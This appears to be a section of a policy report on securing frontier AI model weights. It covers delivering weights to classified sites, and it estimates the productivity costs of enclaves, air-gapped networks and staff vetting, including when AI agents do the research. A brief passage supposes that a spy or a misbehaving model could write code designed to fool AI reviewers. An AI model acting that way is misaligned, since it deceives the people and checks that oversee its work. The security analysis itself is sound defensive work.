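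An OpenAI representative brought the o3 model's weights to the laboratory that May in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. These details come from Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Researchers first used the model for many kinds of science. In August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so they could use it for weapons research, and on August 28 it announced that o3 was running on a classified network.

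By Keating's dates, the weights first spent about three months on a less protected network. Calder should insist on delivering its weights only after the secure network is running.

Armed guards protect the drives from robbery but can't stop a courier from copying them on the way. The decryption key therefore has to travel separately, as it does for drives carried between enclaves, and it should reach the site only after staff have checked that no one tampered with the drives. Every new version of the model needs another delivery.

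A nuclear weapons laboratory already has the guards, cleared staff and secure buildings that Calder would have to pay for, so a copy of the model may be safer there than in Calder's own cloud. But Calder would depend on people it doesn't employ, and it probably couldn't monitor how they used it, since their prompts would be classified.

Other companies are making such placements easier. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud in SCIF-accredited data centers for US intelligence and defense agencies, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). A developer could then deliver one copy of its model to a shared facility instead of one to each agency, though the facility's operators would also need vetting as insiders.

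Agencies that want isolation can also avoid closed models. Palantir offers them Nvidia's open models in air-gapped systems, where they can train a model on their own data and keep the resulting weights (Mitchell 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). These customers mainly want to protect their own secrets. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI because a cloud provider can see everything its clients ask, and cites Samsung source code that leaked through ChatGPT. If Calder refuses to let its weights leave its own buildings, it will probably lose these customers to a free model.

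A placement also has to end safely. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was fast-tracking a move away from Anthropic's models on its classified systems. When a customer leaves, any copies of the weights on its own network, including backups and fine-tuned versions, stay there until someone erases them, and the developer's staff may not be allowed into the rooms where they are kept. Calder should therefore agree with the customer before the first delivery on who will destroy the copies and who will witness it. It could also keep the decryption key in hardware that the customer has to return, so that any forgotten copy would be unreadable.

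## Estimating the productivity cost avoided

Much of the case for tiered isolation is that a company should lose far less work by isolating a small group than by moving everyone into a SCIF, but nobody seems to have measured how much less. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most lab work needs no direct access to frontier weights, which is an informed judgment rather than a count. Thiergart expected compartments as strict as the government's to bring "prohibitive productivity costs", but gave no estimate. Volkov and colleagues believed that reading rooms could easily be cost-effective, but they didn't know whether working in one would reduce evaluators' productivity by 20 percent, a factor of two or a factor of ten, and left the question for later.

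That range is too wide for planning. A job that takes five days at an ordinary desk would take about six in a SCIF at the low end and ten weeks at the high end.

### What other secret work suggests

Contractors that write software for US intelligence agencies have tried something close to tiered isolation, moving whatever they can out of classified rooms. Booz Allen's *Multi-Class Operations to Power Intelligence Missions* describes a program on which the firm picked developers whose work came in small, separable packages and let them work remotely. Their productivity rose by 20 percent. Earlier in the same program, adding developers who did not yet have clearances had saved money without raising productivity.

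If output rises by 20 percent when people leave the classified space, the same work took about 1.2 times as long inside, which matches the low end of the range. But the figure comes from a contractor's marketing, which doesn't explain how the firm measured productivity. Some of the gain may come from working at home. The firm also chose the work that was easiest to move, and work that has to stay inside is probably slowed more by isolation.

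Another contractor reports in FedScoop, a government technology news site, that more than 90 percent of development and configuration can happen on the unclassified side, because usually only the data is secret. A company that wants to protect only its weights is in a similar position. If it also wants to protect its training methods, its code is secret too, so less of the work can happen outside.

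Splitting the work costs money too. *Moving to the Unclassified* (Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for intelligence agencies, concluded that moving unclassified work out of SCIFs might not save money, because the agencies would have to pay for remote access, collaboration software and ways to transfer files between systems. The more likely benefits were needing fewer security clearances and keeping employees longer.

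National laboratories run open and classified networks side by side, so they could provide better evidence. When Los Alamos moved OpenAI's o3 to a secure network in 2025, it could have compared the same scientists' work with the model before and after the move, but no such comparison seems to be public.

Secrecy in the Manhattan Project had costs that no timesheet would record. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating uranium for the bomb, and the Army told its staff very little about what the uranium was for. Feynman, who worked on the project as a young physicist, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that Oak Ridge never managed to measure the uranium's purity correctly from the instructions Los Alamos sent. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against Army policy. He saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified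 uranium the same way.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that a much smaller amount dissolved in water could start a deadly reaction, because water slows neutrons down and makes them far more effective. Feynman inspected the plant and found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, though fairly easy to fix. Nobody at Oak Ridge could have asked Los Alamos about the hazard, because they had never heard of it.

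These stories come from one man, who told them years later to an audience, and the project succeeded. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that the scientists designed and built the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years. The project also had a remedy for delay, since anyone who thought something would set back completion by even a day had orders to telephone General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Nobody knows how long the work would have taken with fewer barriers.

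### Counting the people

Without good measurements, a company can estimate the cost from the number of people inside the enclave, how much slower they work, the time others spend at the boundary, project delays, and hires lost to vetting. The first three can be combined into a total of lost hours.

Take a company larger than Calder, with 2,000 technical staff. Every number here is an assumption:

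- 100 people work inside the enclave and take twice as long over everything. The company loses half their output, or 50 full-time equivalents.
- 600 people work outside but regularly send code in or wait for results. Each loses 30 minutes of an eight-hour day, which comes to 37.5 full-time equivalents.
- The other 1,300 lose nothing.

The total loss is about 88 full-time equivalents, or a little over 4 percent of the technical staff. If all 2,000 people worked inside the enclaves at half speed, the company would lose 1,000 full-time equivalents.

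The slowdown inside the enclave is the least certain of these numbers, so it is worth varying across the whole range that Volkov and colleagues did not rule out. In the table, their 20 percent means that work takes 1.2 times as long.

| How long work takes inside | Loss with 100 people inside and 600 at the boundary | Loss with all 2,000 inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times as long | 54 | 333 |
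| 2 times as long | 88 | 1,000 |
| 10 times as long | 128 | 1,800 |

The tiered company's loss little more than doubles across the range, because it would lose only 100 even if the people inside produced nothing. If everyone works inside, the loss ranges from a sixth to nine-tenths of the company's output. A company that doesn't know how much a SCIF slows people down therefore risks much less by isolating only a few of them.

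Time lost at the boundary has a large effect on the total. If the 600 people lost a full hour a day instead of half an hour, the total would rise by another 38, nearly as much as if the people inside worked at a tenth of their normal speed instead of half. Better software for submitting jobs could therefore be a better investment than more comfortable rooms.

The table also assumes that the company can accept less work from the enclave. If it needs the same output as before, it has to send in more people. At half speed, that means 200 people instead of 100, and the company loses the work the extra 100 would have done outside. At a tenth of normal speed, it would need 1,000 people in the enclave, half its technical staff, so it could no longer isolate only a few people.

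### Why headcount misleads

A company usually cares less about the hours it loses than about when the next model is ready. Suppose a fifth of a project's elapsed time has to pass through the enclave, because the team needs to fine-tune the flagship or examine its weights. If isolation makes that part take *s* times as long, the project takes 0.8 + 0.2 × *s* times as long as before. The same calculation works for any other share:

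| Share of the project's time in the enclave | Enclave part takes 1.2 times as long | 2 times as long | 10 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 percent | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 50 percent | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

A six-month project that spends a fifth of its time in the enclave finishes a week late in the mildest case, five weeks late if the enclave work takes twice as long, and almost 11 months late in the worst case. The headcount estimates for the last two cases differ much less, at 88 and 128 people. But five weeks is more than a third of the 93 days that separated Kimi from the closed model it matched, and 11 months is several times as long as that lead.

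Some kinds of work could come close to a tenfold slowdown. Debugging, for example, consists of many short attempts, each depending on the result of the last. Ten one-hour attempts take a little over one working day. If each has to wait a day for testing and signing, they take two weeks, or eight times as long. The engineer can do other work in the meantime, so the company may lose few working hours even though the project falls far behind.

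The rules may also make outages worse. At the top level for protecting insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow no exceptions to the strict operating rules, even during an outage. If the only approved transfer system fails for two days, everyone who needs it has to wait.

Elapsed time can also exaggerate the cost, because a delay matters only if it holds up the rest of the project. A team that can prepare the next data set while work on the current one continues in the enclave loses less than the formula implies. Companies can also rearrange projects so that fewer steps need the flagship model, for example by settling most design questions on small models first. Even so, the share of time spent in the enclave is the most useful number to know, and no published source gives it.

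### When the whole research network goes offline

The first estimate assumes that the 1,900 people outside the enclave keep their internet access, but in the SL5 draft they lose it because the research network around the enclaves is also air-gapped. Thiergart and colleagues want a standard that is sensitive to competitive pressure and the speed of innovation, but they don't estimate how much losing internet access would reduce productivity.

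If losing the internet makes each of the 1,900 people 10 percent less productive, the company loses another 190 full-time equivalents. The total loss more than triples, from 88 to about 278, but is still far below the 1,000 lost by moving everyone into the enclave.

Each percentage point of lost productivity is equivalent to losing 19 people. If losing the internet lowers productivity by just under 5 percent, that loss equals the total in the first estimate. The SL5 layout's loss in headcount terms therefore depends mainly on the assumed effect of losing the internet, and hardly at all on how unpleasant the enclave is.

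Several studies bear on the assumption, though none concerns an air gap. *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) compares economists in mainland China with economists in neighboring regions after Google's sudden withdrawal from the mainland. The mainland economists' output fell by about 28 percent in volume and 30 percent in citations, according to the abstract posted by Digital Scholarship. A 28 percent loss among the 1,900 researchers would equal 532 full-time equivalents and bring the total to about 620. Zheng and Wang found that blocking Google changed how Chinese inventors searched for knowledge and reduced the economic value of their inventions. A count of working hours would miss that loss, since the inventors may have worked just as long.

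Software developers may adapt faster. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. When Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian developers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. ChatGPT was only months old at the time, and programmers depend on AI far more now.

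The recovery is also less reassuring than it looks, because people in Italy made much more use of tools to bypass the ban over the same period. Bypassing the restrictions on an isolated network would be a security breach.

An AI company's researchers would lose more than one search engine or chatbot, but the company could do more to make up for the loss. It could store copies of papers, software documentation and reference works on the research network, and run its own models there in place of outside coding assistants. The SL5 draft also allows unprotected areas in the same building, where researchers could look things up on an ordinary computer, though they would have to memorize the answer or send it through screening. A 10 percent loss of productivity seems a reasonable planning figure, but the evidence is compatible with anything from almost nothing to about 30 percent.

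If none of the 1,900 researchers had the top level of vetting and one escort could watch ten of them, the escort rule would require 190 escorts at any time. Relaxing it for research offices could save about as much labor as restoring everyone's internet access, probably at a lower risk. Ten minutes a day per researcher at lockers and mantraps would take up another 40 full-time equivalents.

### The cost of lost hiring

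Vetting delays new employees and deters others from joining. The standard US government background check can take months or years. AI Frontiers adds that the checks might be impossible to complete for a large fraction of the people a government AI project would want, since by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Thiergart thinks US clearance procedures are too slow for the industry and that the industry has no time to switch to an all-citizen staff.

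The research time lost to vetting depends on how many jobs need the top level. Suppose 15 percent of the technical staff leave each year, so the company hires 300 replacements, and each check takes six months. If only the 100 enclave jobs need it, 15 new hires a year have to wait, and the company loses at most 7.5 person-years. The loss would be smaller because they can do other research while they wait. If every research job needs it, as a literal reading of the SL5 draft implies, 300 people wait and the company loses up to 150 person-years a year, most of what it would lose from going offline. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting if other safeguards compensate, which could recover much of that time.

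The productivity lost when candidates refuse the job or fail the check is harder to estimate. Suppose half of the 300 hires are second choices who get 10 percent less done. The company then loses another 15 full-time equivalents with each year's intake, until most of the staff has turned over. This assumes researchers are fairly interchangeable. If a handful of people produce most of the important ideas, losing one of them to a rival without an air gap could reduce output more than all the waiting does.

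Companies can pay people extra to work in an enclave. *Reimagining the SCIF Life*, published by the US intelligence industry association INSA, proposes compensation similar to a 25 percent salary bonus for people who spend at least three-quarters of the month in a SCIF. At an assumed salary of $600,000, the bonus would cost $15 million a year for 100 people and $300 million for 2,000. Money would help less with people who object to the monitoring or to restrictions on their next job.

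Government vetting might find spies that a private investigation would miss, but it could take longer to arrange. MITRE's *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026), which examined security delays in US defense contracting, found that reviews of foreign ownership, control or influence can routinely take more than 40 weeks, according to ExecutiveGov. These reviews cover the company, not its employees, so an AI developer with foreign investors might have to finish one before it could get anyone cleared. MITRE traced many of the delays to officials applying existing rules inconsistently, so new legislation alone might not shorten them.

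### When AI agents do the research

One effect of automated AI research, the SL5 draft's main use case, is to lower these estimates. Agents don't commute, need background checks, or leave for companies with better working conditions. As they take over more of the work, slowing down the remaining people reduces output less. A company whose research is done mostly by AI could probably put its whole research network behind an air gap without losing too much productivity, even if a company of 2,000 human researchers could not.

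But their code and results still have to cross the boundary. Software can handle most transfers between the enclave and the confined machines outside, because code that doesn't access the weights can run without full human review. Any program that works directly on the weights must still be tested and signed.

That leaves the enclave as the slow part of a much faster process. Suppose a project takes eight days of coding and small experiments outside the enclave and two days of work on the flagship inside it. If agents do the eight days' work in 0.8 days, the project takes 2.8 days, and the share of time spent in the enclave rises from 20 to 71 percent. If isolation doubles the time the enclave work takes, the agents' project takes 4.8 days, 1.7 times as long as without isolation, while the human team's project takes 1.2 times as long. If isolation makes the enclave work take ten times as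 long, the agents' project takes 7.4 times as long.

Human reviewers could easily become the bottleneck. If agents submit 1,000 programs a day that need the flagship and a reviewer can check 20, the company needs 50 reviewers, and 100 once the agents get twice as fast. The company could get by with fewer reviewers if agents mostly chose settings in tools that reviewers had already approved, because most jobs would then contain no new code. AI could also do some of the reviewing, but a spy or a misbehaving model might write code designed to fool it.

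Delay also sacrifices more progress when the field is moving faster. If AI doubles the pace of progress, a five-week delay loses as much progress as a ten-week delay did before. A stolen model would be worth more to a thief for the same reason, so faster progress increases both the productivity lost to isolation and the value of what isolation protects.

The best response is probably to keep the agents' fast experiment loops outside the enclave. An agent that tries 50 ideas on small models and sends in the best two rarely crosses the boundary. But tiered isolation may save little time compared with isolating everything if the agent has to adjust the flagship model after every idea, because it then crosses the boundary constantly.

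### Whether the cost is worth paying

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly disagreed about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration or company culture. They disagreed less about the size of the cost than about whether the benefits justified it for a particular organization. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong security would be expensive.

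People can agree on the cost of isolation and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is worthwhile, because they assume different losses from a theft. If each technical employee costs $600,000 a year, the first estimate, for the weights-only enclave, comes to about $53 million a year. The SL5 layout with a 10 percent internet loss comes to $167 million, and moving everyone inside comes to $600 million. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and isolation lowers the chance of one by ten percentage points a year, the expected annual benefit is $100 million, which covers the cost of only the weights-only enclave. If the theft would cost $5 billion, the benefit is $500 million, which also covers the cost of the SL5 layout but not of moving everyone inside.

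These sums leave out delay, hiring and construction. A SCIF can cost up to twice as much as standard commercial space, according to James in the US Air Force's journal *Æther*. The sums also leave out harm to everyone else, and Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the damage if someone compromises its systems. An enclave can therefore be worth it for the public even when the company is right that it isn't worth it commercially.

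The burden also rises unevenly with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it minimal at the first two levels for insights and noticeable from the third, where controls on copying and screen capture and a ban on removable drives begin to hinder researchers. Most of the labor in the estimates above comes from the top levels. A company unsure whether it needs those levels can start with the lower ones while it finds out how burdensome the top ones would be.

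### What a pilot could measure

The two most important inputs are how much productivity researchers lose when their network has no internet and what share of a project's elapsed time depends on the enclave. A company could estimate the second from records it probably already has. Job logs show when each team used the flagship, and project plans show which work was waiting for it. The company could also delay some flagship jobs by a day and measure how much later the projects finish.

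To measure the first, the company could set up an isolated network with stored reference material and its own AI models. Volunteers could spend two months on it and two months on the normal network, with half starting on each, so that each person's work on one can be compared with their work on the other. The company should discard data from the first weeks, since the Italian developers' output halved and recovered within days. It should judge the quality of the results as well as the amount of code, because the studies of Chinese researchers suggest that quality can fall too.

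A small trial would give only a rough estimate of the productivity loss. If a person's measured output typically varies by 30 percent between periods for unrelated reasons, a company needs about 140 volunteers to estimate the loss to within five percentage points. Across 1,900 researchers, five points equals the output of 95 people, so even that trial would leave the cost quite uncertain. Volunteers are also likely to be more tolerant of isolation than their colleagues.

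Some preparation barely reduces productivity. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, suggests recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and finding a substitute for each. For example, the company could download Wikipedia and give some employees a separate personal computer for social media. The post also suggests giving engineers a rough version of a secure way to access the weights, collecting their complaints, and letting them return to the old method while developers improve the new one. If the company waits until security is urgent, it will have to impose whatever it can build quickly, which would hurt productivity much more.

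Nevo makes a similar case for the whole country. He wants the US to develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all at once, and he says developing them does not in itself slow AI progress. His proposed pilot facilities would only run finished models, so they could show how long repairs and approvals take but would provide little evidence about research.

A pilot should also count workarounds, because a control that seems to slow work very little may be one that people avoid. At Los Alamos, workmen who lived outside the fence cut a hole in it to save the walk to the gate. The laboratory's library had a vault and armed guards, but a colleague of Feynman's got tired of going back and forth to it, copied every document and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets. When Feynman needed documents after the war, he guessed the combination to one cabinet, which came from the digits of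 the mathematical constant *e*, and it opened all nine.
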